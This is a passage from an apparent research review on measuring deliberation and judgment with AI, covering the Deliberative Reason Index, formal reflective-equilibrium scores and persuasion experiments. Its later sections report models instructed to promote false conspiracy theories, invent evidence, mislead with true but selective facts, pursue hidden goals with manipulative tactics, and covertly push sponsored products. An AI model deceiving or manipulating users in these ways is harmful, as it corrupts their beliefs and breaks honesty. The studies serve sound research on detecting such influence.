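This formula can produce scores below −1, although Flechtner describes the scale as running from −1 to 1. The gap between two correlations can be as large as 2, so two people who agree completely on the considerations and rank the options in opposite orders would score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Larger groups can also score below −1. If five people agree completely on the considerations but split into camps of two and three with opposite rankings, six of the ten pairs have a gap of 2, the average gap is 1.2, and the DRI is −1.4. Such groups must be very rare, because Niemeyer and colleagues report that most forums score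 between 0 and 1.

Studies may also use different versions of the formula. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair on a graph, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on options along the other. They then measure the pair's perpendicular distance from the diagonal where the two are equal. That distance is the gap divided by √2. Putting it into the formula above without adjusting the multiplier would give the group of three a score of 0.72 instead of 0.6. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the DRI, offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula. Before comparing scores from two studies, readers should check that both used the same version.

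The score also depends on the length of the survey. If people answered a survey with 30 considerations at random, the formula would give them roughly 0.1 with five options to rank and 0.4 with ten. The score is lower with five because correlations between short rankings vary more by chance, which produces larger gaps. A score of 0.4 could therefore reflect real understanding in one study and noise in another. The software has a permutation test that estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the group's. Comparing a group's scores on the same survey before and after deliberation avoids much of the problem.

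### What the index has found in citizens' forums

In the Queensland jury, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think that campaigners on both sides had divided people who agreed on many of the considerations, and that deliberation let them connect those considerations to the options. The score rose in 16 of 19 forums on topics from climate change to medical research. The average gain from deliberating was 0.113 in a model that allowed for differences between forums.

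*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 forums and 427 people. The average improvement was 0.89 SD. Scores rose significantly in 14 forums, fell significantly in one, and did not change significantly in the other seven. The average may be less certain than it looks, because each pair's gap counts towards both people's scores, so the scores are not independent.

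Niemeyer and colleagues found larger gains from deliberation in forums that began with group building, such as having participants write their own rules for discussion. Veri and Niemeyer report that gains were weak or absent when people with a direct stake in the issue had real influence over the decision, and weak in short forums that had no group building and ended with a vote. They suggest that an approaching vote encourages people to defend a position instead of integrating new reasons. Because there were only 22 forums, with few examples of each combination of conditions, these patterns are useful suggestions for organisers rather than firm rules.

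Most of these results compare the same group before and after discussion, so something other than discussion could have caused the gains. At a forum in Uppsala, Sweden, the scores of both deliberating groups improved, while the score of a control group that only completed the surveys did not. Information alone can also raise the DRI, and Niemeyer and colleagues say its effect is hard to separate from the effect of discussion.

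Niemeyer and colleagues also consider whether pressure to conform could explain the results. If people conformed only on the options, the gaps would usually grow and the score would fall, but if they also conformed on the reasons, the score would rise. The researchers reply that participants answered in private, and that pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and options also became more consistent. This is good evidence that conformity does not explain all of the gains, though people can adopt a group's understanding of an issue without feeling pressured.

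### Model groups that discuss well but gain little

Flechtner applied both kinds of measure to discussions between language models. Each of the 1,980 runs involved five AI agents and one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents came from 11 set-ups based on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. The agents completed the DRI survey twice. In 1,320 runs they discussed the topic in between, and in the other 660, which served as a control, they did not.

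Flechtner scored the discussions with AQuA, on a scale from 0 to 4. The models averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for human participants in Europolis, a European deliberative poll. When the models had detailed instructions about good deliberation, discussion raised their DRI by about 0.03 more than answering the survey twice did. In the 12 human assemblies, DRI rose by about 0.10.

The models did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, where their DRI rose by about 0.24. It fell on more contested topics, such as Swiss health care and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner found that the agents wrote long, respectful messages but rarely defended incompatible positions. Their survey answers also started out much more alike than people's, with an average distance between agents about a third of that between people.

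Lack of variety may not be the whole explanation. In a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints based on the answers of real assembly members. The agents started further apart than people do, but their DRI still did not improve. They came to agree more on the considerations but not on the options, whereas people in the assemblies had come to agree more on both.

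The comparison with people is rougher than the averages alone make it look. The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap, running from −0.004 to 0.076 for the models and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The two human benchmarks also came from different people, with the discussion scores taken from Europolis and the DRI scores from the citizens' assemblies. And the second survey showed the agents their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves.

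Even so, the study shows that the two scores do not always rise together. A group can have a polite, well-argued discussion while its members' reasons and choices become hardly any more consistent. So although the chatbot tested by Li and colleagues raised DQI scores, nobody knows whether it would also have raised the DRI.

No people took part in the discussions in Flechtner's study, so it doesn't measure how AI affects people's judgment. A model that gains little from discussion with copies of itself might still generate a useful question for a person. Flechtner accepts that models can help with tasks such as reflection prompts and translation, as long as people do the deliberating. Researchers could also use the DRI to test AI mediators like the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups to agree on. The DRI could show whether people have understood each other's reasons or only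 accepted the wording.

### Consistent reasoning from a false picture

A high DRI doesn't mean a group has understood the issue correctly. Suppose everyone in a discussion of facial recognition comes to believe that the cameras never make mistakes. People who care most about safety now support the cameras, people who care most about privacy oppose them, and nobody is torn by worries about wrongful arrest. The score goes up because people's reasons and choices match more closely than before, but the group now ignores a risk it ought to consider.

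This problem could be worse with AI than in an ordinary forum. Niemeyer and colleagues doubt that experts' framing explains their results, partly because forums expose people to several competing perspectives. If every participant prepares with the same chatbot, they may all learn the same way of connecting reasons to options, including its mistakes. The group's DRI would rise just as it would if participants had understood one another better. Researchers could detect some of this by adding factual questions to the survey, or by assigning members of each group to chatbots from different developers.

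The list of considerations can also distort the score, because the DRI only covers what is on the list. Suppose two people give the same ratings to every statement about facial recognition but rank the options differently, because one of them was once wrongly arrested. If no statement mentions wrongful arrest, the pair looks inconsistent, although both have reasoned well. Researchers usually draw up the list from interviews and media coverage, which takes a lot of work. Flechtner reduced this work by building a system that uses a language model to write statements from news articles, and applied it to a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs. But if similar models write both the briefing and the survey, they may leave the same consideration out of each, and the omission would not show up in the score.

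Because the DRI compares people with one another, it can't show whether the woman who changed her mind about basic income has a coherent view of her own. But the people compared don't need to have met, so researchers could give the survey to a random sample of people who had each talked to a chatbot alone, and to a control group, and compare scores. A higher score among the chatbot users would mean that their reasons and choices fitted together better across the sample. Researchers would still have to check what the chatbot told the users to find out whether they had reasoned from an accurate and balanced picture.

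## Testing whether judgments and principles fit together

Researchers need a different test from the DRI to find conflicts within one person's views. For example, the woman who moved from 2 to 4 on basic income might now support the payment but still believe that nobody who can work should receive money without working. Reflective equilibrium is both a procedure for resolving such conflicts and the state that procedure aims at. Researchers can turn parts of the procedure into tests for someone who has talked with an AI system.

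### The procedure

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in the 1950s. We trust a rule of inference because it yields conclusions we accept. If it yields one we can't accept, we give up the rule, unless we would rather give up our objection. Rawls applied the idea to morality. A person begins with considered judgments, often about particular cases, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing.

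Suppose the woman thinks the state should support a man whose factory has closed and a mother who gave up work to care for a disabled son, but not a healthy man who would rather surf than work. A chatbot suggests that people deserve support if they contribute what they can, a principle that explains all three judgments. She likes it until she realises that it would let the state leave the surfer to starve. She could remove the conflict either by adding a minimum that nobody may fall below or by accepting that the surfer must work or go hungry.

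Narrow reflective equilibrium matches principles to a person's initial judgments, with only minor corrections. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide version, which also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The woman might, for example, consider evidence on whether people work less when they receive unconditional payments. Daniels required background theories to have some independent support. If she believes that such payments make people idle only because she disapproves of paying the surfer, that belief adds nothing to her case against paying him.

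The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of the wide method impossibly demanding, because it requires considering every relevant principle, argument and theory. A conversation with a chatbot can cover only a few of the strongest rival views.

### Scoring a position

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the procedure into a formal model. This is still unusual, and Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) remark on how few people have worked the method out in detail. The model treats a topic as a list of *N* yes-or-no questions. A person's commitments are the answers she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, describe the combination:

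- Account, *A* = 1 − (*D*/*N*)², measures how well the theory covers her commitments. *D* adds 1 for each commitment that the principles contradict or fail to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which she has taken no view.
- Systematicity, *S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)², rewards a theory that explains a lot with a little. *p* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of answers that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
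- Faithfulness, *F* = 1 − (*L*/*N*)², measures how far she has kept her initial commitments. *L* is the number she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub>*A* + α<sub>S</sub>*S* + α<sub>F</sub>*F*,

with weights that add up to 1.

Adding exceptions to rescue a principle lowers the systematicity score. Three principles with six implications score 1 − (2/6)² = 0.89, but six principles that imply only themselves score 1 − (5/6)² = 0.31. A single principle always scores 1, however little it covers, but its account score will be low if it leaves most of her judgments unexplained.

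With made-up scores for the woman, the calculation might look like this:

| | Weight | Before the dialogue | After the dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Faithfulness | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Overall score | | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Her faithfulness starts at 1.0 because she hasn't yet changed anything. She then gives up some initial judgments, and her remaining views fit together better under simpler principles.

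Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the weights. Account and systematicity each rise by 0.3 while faithfulness falls by 0.4, so the overall change is 0.3(1 − α<sub>F</sub>) − 0.4α<sub>F</sub>, or 0.3 − 0.7α<sub>F</sub>, where α<sub>F</sub> is the weight on faithfulness. The change is positive only if α<sub>F</sub> is below about 0.43. A researcher who gave more weight than that to people's first convictions would conclude that the dialogue had made the person's position worse. Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their examples. They leave open whether the weights should be the same for every topic and whether each person may choose them. A study should therefore fix its weights in advance and report how far they could change without reversing the result.

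The model also describes how a person might reach equilibrium. She chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, this process ended at the highest possible score 95% of the time, which is reassuring about the model. But a rising score is weak evidence that a conversation improved someone's judgments, because the score never falls for anyone who follows these steps, even if a chatbot has steered them to a bad principle.

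*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes close to measuring account, or how well principles fit judgments, in real people. Nine participants spent about 18 minutes in a reflective dialogue with an AI system and judged 50 moral dilemmas. A model of each person's values, built from the dialogue, predicted that person's judgments with 65% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline. With so few participants, the estimate of the 12-point gain is rough, with a confidence interval of 4 to 27 points. The dialogue may also have improved predictions by revealing more about the participants' views without making those views more coherent.

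### Four tests for a person

Researchers don't need to calculate the full score to test coherence. They can give the woman specific tasks after her conversation:

| Test | Example | Evidence from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency across matched cases | Does she treat a father who stays at home with a toddler as she treats a mother who does? | Researchers have compared answers to pairs of moral dilemmas, without a chatbot. |
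| Stability under reordering and rewording | Does her verdict on the carer change if she reads about the surfer first? | Researchers have tested reordering on moral judgments, without a chatbot. |
| Applying a principle to a new case unaided | What does her principle imply for a student who volunteers full-time? | Researchers have tested transfer after AI conversations, but mainly on factual skills. |
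| Accepting unwelcome implications | Will she accept that a nurse's taxes would help to pay the surfer? | This is only a proposal. |

Matched cases should differ only in ways that the participant considers irrelevant. Researchers should ask her which differences matter before they show her the pair, since she may have a good reason for a distinction they think is trivial.

Much of the evidence on matched cases comes from trolley dilemmas. In the "switch" version, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the "push" version, the only way to save the five is to push one person into its path. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) discusses an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which people were more likely to rate the two actions alike if they read the push version first. Reading it first shifted their average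 rating of the switch version by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think people saw no relevant difference between the cases and made their judgments consistent. Rehren and Blunden are doubtful because other explanations are possible. For example, the causal structure of the first case may affect how people picture the second.

Even if Kumar and Campbell are right, the result complicates a test of AI influence, because the order of the cases affected which judgment people revised. A chatbot that opens with the surfer might lead the woman to oppose unconditional support in every case, while one that opens with the carer might lead her to approve it in every case. She would pass the matched-cases test after either conversation.

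Stability tests can detect some of this. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied whether people learned first about an offender's intention or about the harm done, and whether they first judged wrongness or punishment. Neither order should matter, but the experiment found evidence that both did. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes order effects as widespread in moral decisions. Research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found them in professional philosophers too, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced them.

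It would therefore be unfair to expect the woman's answers to stay exactly the same. If researchers ask her the same questions twice, she may also remember her answers, or change them for reasons unrelated to the order of the questions. It is better to randomly assign different orders to different people, then check whether the order makes less difference among people who have talked to the chatbot than among a control group.

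Even a clear gain in stability might not reflect better judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model by rewarding it for moral arguments that it rated highly itself. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the model heard each side of a personal conflict separately, it still agreed with the speaker about as often as before (45.3% and 44.0%). It also accepted users' framing more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The study didn't involve people, but a confident chatbot could also make a person's judgments more consistent without improving them. Researchers could check for this by describing a dispute over benefits from the claimant's side to some participants and from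 the taxpayer's side to others.

### Using a principle without help

A new case can show whether the woman has understood her principle or only remembers the chatbot's conclusion. She would write down the principle, then judge cases the conversation hadn't covered, without the chatbot. Other people, who hadn't seen her answers, would work out what the principle implies for each case. If her answers differed from theirs, she should have a chance to explain why. The difference wouldn't automatically count against her, because a new case can be a good reason to revise a principle.

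Experiments on other skills suggest that people who do better with an AI system's help may not do better without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people tried to tell real news items from fakes over a month. Their accuracy improved by an average of 21% while they discussed the items with a chatbot. On new items without its help, they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than in week 0. Fatigue or boredom might explain some of the decline, but there was no sign that the conversations had taught them to judge for themselves.

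The chatbot's method may matter. Rani and colleagues' chatbot argued for the right answer, whereas the AI tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) used questions to help people correct their own mistakes. The people it tutored scored 9 percentage points higher on new questions about the objectives they had practised than people who had only received explanations, but no higher on questions that went beyond those objectives. If moral principles work the same way, the woman might apply hers to another kind of carer but not to pensions, so the test should include both close and distant cases.

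In the test of unwelcome implications, researchers could ask committed opponents of the woman's principle to list its worst consequences, then put these to her in private. She might accept a consequence, revise the principle, or keep both the principle and her objection to the consequence. Only the last response leaves a conflict. Accepting a consequence shouldn't score higher than revising the principle, because that would favour people willing to accept anything.

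### Two assistants and the same score

Suppose a chatbot persuades the woman that support should depend on contribution, so she rejects basic income. If a different chatbot had instead persuaded her that everyone has an unconditional claim to a minimum income, she would support it. In both cases, her new principle scores 0.9 for covering most of her judgments, 0.8 for having few exceptions, and 0.6 for faithfulness, because she abandons some of her original views. Her overall score is 0.78 either way. Faithfulness depends on how many initial judgments she gave up, not on which ones, so the score gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

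In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, an imaginary person begins with five judgments that are consistent but don't follow from one another. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth. A second principle, incompatible with the first, implies a different three and contradicts another. Whichever principle she adopts, she gives up two of her original judgments and ends with a simple theory that fits all her remaining views. Both outcomes have the highest possible score. The simulation chooses between them at random, but in a conversation the chatbot could determine the outcome by proposing one principle first.

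*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence in real people. The researchers built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that favoured whatever produced the greatest overall well-being. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better overall outcome. In the other ten it would not, so both moral theories reject it.

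Comparing the two sets gives each person a separate score for each way of judging. If someone rejects the harmful act in a share *i* of the first set and a share *c* of the second, the usual formulas are

*U* = *c* − *i* and *R* = *i* / (1 − *U*),

where *U* is the utilitarian inclination and *R* the rule-based one. Someone who rejects the act in 5 of the first ten dilemmas and 9 of the second ten has a *U* of 0.4 and an *R* of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

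After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 SD higher on *R* than the other group, and people who had talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.98 SD higher on *U*. Two weeks later, the differences were smaller but still significant. Each group had moved towards a recognised moral theory, but the two theories conflict, so a closer fit with a theory can't show which group's judgments had improved, if either had.

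A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included something like a test on new cases. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclinations, which reduced their agreement with 10 of the policies, including abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of the policies. Someone applying a moral rule case by case would probably accept some of these policies and reject others. Lower agreement with nearly all of them looks more like a general reluctance to change things, which is roughly what Lyu and colleagues had predicted. The conversations affected judgments on new questions, but this doesn't show that people applied a principle well.

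### Coherent prejudice

The oldest objection to reflective equilibrium is that coherent beliefs can still be wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. If the woman starts out convinced that poor people are lazy, a chatbot can make her prejudice more systematic by helping her find principles that fit her judgments about benefits, and her score will rise.

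Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium would test the prejudice against background theories that have independent support. She would have to reconcile her view with evidence about how many benefit claimants are working, caring for someone or too ill to work. Beisbart and colleagues' model covers only the narrow version, but they explain how to add a background theory as a fixed constraint that her commitments and principles may not contradict. Researchers could choose well-established findings as constraints and have both supporters and opponents of basic income check the list.

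This reply works well against prejudices that depend on factual mistakes, but less well against those of a person who knows the facts and cares less about some people than others. Defenders of the method accept that someone who starts with sufficiently unreasonable convictions may end with unreasonable ones, much as a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism may reach bad conclusions while appearing to follow scientific procedure.

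A result about language models helps explain when coherence is useful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that make a model's answers more accurate by making them fit together, without telling it which answers are right. The paper proves that the guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model's starting assumptions are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. So coherence helps correct scattered errors if most of the starting point is sound, which is a good reason to keep Rawls's conditions on the initial judgments. But people don't agree on the correct answers about basic income, so we can't use them to check how sound the woman's starting point was.

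### Borrowed reasons

Another problem is that a fluent assistant can supply reasons for a view someone adopted on other grounds. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested the effect of advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. Someone who received the argument could sincerely cite it afterwards, even if the advice alone would have had the same effect.

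Large changes of mind don't show how much people were influenced by reasons either. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after an LLM argued against it. The study had no comparison group that received counterarguments from people, so it can't show whether it mattered that the arguments came from an LLM. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their training method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance. These could raise account and systematicity just as much as reasons that had changed someone's mind.

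Researchers could look for borrowed reasons by asking the woman to explain her view without the chatbot, then giving her a strong objection to her main reason. If she can't answer it but remains just as confident, that reason probably wasn't supporting her view. One such result is only weak evidence of rationalisation, since she may have other good reasons. If she abandons each reason in turn and her confidence never changes, rationalisation becomes more likely.

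### Starting from different points

Researchers could also test a coherent view by checking whether people reach it from different starting points. They could randomly vary which case or principle opens the conversation and which of two opposed assistants each person talks to first, with everyone eventually talking to both. If final views are similar across these groups, the starting point probably had little lasting influence. Both assistants could still share a mistake, so researchers would also need to check the facts and arguments in the transcripts.

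If the final views differ, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests finding where they diverged and asking which decision was better. This is easier with chatbot transcripts than with private reflection. The woman's two imagined conversations might have diverged when one chatbot falsely claimed that most people stop working when they receive a basic income. That would be a good reason to distrust the view she reached in that conversation. They might instead have diverged when she chose between rewarding contribution and preventing poverty, in which case a careful reviewer might find no error in either choice.

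Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views can be equally justified. If so, 0.78 could be a fair score for either position the woman might have reached, but it wouldn't show how much the chatbot's instructions determined which one she did reach. Experiments can measure that influence directly by randomly assigning people to assistants that argue opposite sides.

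## Persuasion experiments and what they show about judgment

Most persuasion experiments give each participant one side of an issue. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group gives the same ratings without a persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. Researchers use the first rating mainly to make the estimate more precise and to see whether the effect differs between supporters and opponents.

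In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI raised agreement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a change in average agreement, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, although researchers often call these points percentage points.

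The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, unlike the ordinary chatbots that Hewitt and colleagues compared with deliberative polls. The results therefore show what a model can do when told to change people's minds.

### Arguing both sides

In a counterbalanced design, researchers randomly assign each person to one of two assistants, which are instructed to argue opposite sides of the same question. Suppose 400 people rate basic income from 0 to 10, with an average of 5.0. Half then talk to an assistant that argues for it, and their final ratings average 6.0. The other half talk to an assistant that argues against it, and their final ratings average 4.1. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in their assistants' instructions, so those instructions account for the 1.9-point gap.

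Pooling all 400 people would hide this, because the changes of +1.0 and −0.9 nearly cancel out.

The gap doesn't show which assistant was more effective, because opinions might have changed without either assistant. Suppose a control group that talked about holidays ended at 5.2. Compared with that group, the assistant in favour moved people by 0.8 points and the one against moved them by 1.1.

The 1.9-point gap measures how much the assistants shifted people's views, but it doesn't prove that they made people's judgment worse. Each assistant may have given people accurate, relevant facts they didn't know, and such facts should usually change their views. A gap of zero wouldn't show good judgment either, since people who ignore every argument would also produce one.

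Still, the averages of 6.0 and 4.1 can't both match what people would think after hearing the whole case. If each group then talked to the other assistant, researchers could see how much of the gap remains once everyone has heard both sides. If the gap reversed, people would seem to be following whichever assistant they talked to last.

It also matters whether people know that an assistant is arguing a side. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short warning that models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced belief change by 48%, so about half of the usual effect seems to depend on people not having this possibility in mind. But the experiments don't show that people discounted the right arguments,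 because a general warning can make someone suspicious of good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Opposite sides of a factual question

Nobody can say which of the two basic income groups moved in the right direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, chose questions for which the right direction is usually known. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

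The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants' average belief in their theory began at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, but the first made people's beliefs less accurate and the second made them more accurate. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

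Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing the largest changes. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Researchers can't rely on participants' ratings of the model to tell which conversations misled people. In the first two experiments, people who heard the model argue for their theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and no more biased, than people who heard it argue against the theory did. But an analysis that pooled all four experiments found better ratings for the model that argued against the theory.

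In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims supporting the theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect of arguing for a theory also fell, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against one stayed at about 11 points.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but didn't, which was about 15% of the conversations with that instruction. In these, the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model followed its instructions, its effect was only 64% as large as it was without the accuracy rule.

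In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by about 5 points in the third experiment and by more than 10 in each of the first two. A fact-checker checking each claim would find little wrong with many of these conversations. But a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion, which researchers call paltering. Detecting corruption therefore also requires someone to judge whether the claims support the conclusion.

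The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A result about AI persuasion may therefore depend heavily on which model the researchers used.

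Participants in this experiment also drafted social media posts about their theory and said how likely they would be to share them. The proportion who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for a theory affected posting much less, even with models that raised private belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false. If so, a private rating may not reflect the standard of evidence they apply in public.

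### Does a correction reverse the change?

A view that depends on false claims should weaken when the person learns that the claims are false. After the model had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, average belief rose from 55 to about 69 after the model promoted the theory, then fell to about 49 after the correction, significantly below where it began.

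This is encouraging, because people could give up a belief once they learned that its support was false. But the correction also came from a chatbot, only minutes later, and some people may have agreed with the last thing they heard.

The fourth experiment partly checks whether people were merely reacting against a chatbot that had misled them. When the model had argued against a theory, correcting its false claims did not undo the fall in belief, whereas people who were merely reacting would probably have moved back towards the theory. The check would be stronger if more of the theories had been true, because people could then have shown that a correction can raise a belief as well as lower it.

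### Why more claims persuade

Part of the reason a model can argue for a falsehood as effectively as for the truth seems to be that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned their models to different persuasive strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

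Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, but the share of accurate claims fell as the number of claims rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information rather than other strategies, its checkable claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Participants therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

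Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

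Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the effect of quantity more directly. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, human and AI persuaders argued for the same positions on UK policy. The effects are in points of agreement, relative to people who chatted about a non-political topic:

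| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

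The limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but the limit also shortened the messages and slowed the conversation, so its effect can't be attributed to the number of claims alone.

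Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each fact may add to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, regardless of what the arguments say. Only this third explanation is incompatible with careful judgment. Researchers could test for it by adding true but trivial claims to some conversations. If these persuaded people as much as important facts did, listeners would seem to be responding to the number of claims.

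A rapid stream of text could also leave people too little time to think of objections, which would degrade their judgment even if every claim were true. Changes that come from shallow thinking usually fade faster, but 14% of the AI's original effect remained after five to ten months, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is some evidence against the worry, although both effects were small by then.

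Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A survey that asks people whether a conversation informed them can therefore record false beliefs as learning.

### Counting manipulative tactics

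Researchers can look for manipulative behaviour in the transcripts instead of checking facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour separately from its effect on people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on questions of public policy, investment and health.

Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but without those instructions and with a rule against deceiving them. A control group read cards that favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The effects therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

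In the policy conversations, another model searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy views. Both changed them more than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on outsiders with more. These correlations are exploratory and don't show that any tactic caused people to change their views or resist changing them.

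How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of their effect, and a large effect doesn't prove that the model used them. The list also omits the selective use of true facts, so a model that misled people in the way Costello and colleagues describe could be recorded as using no manipulative tactics. Asking users won't necessarily reveal the problem either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted such books, but only 18% detected the bias.

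### Does knowledge improve?

A more direct test of judgment is whether people come to believe more truths and fewer falsehoods. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again.

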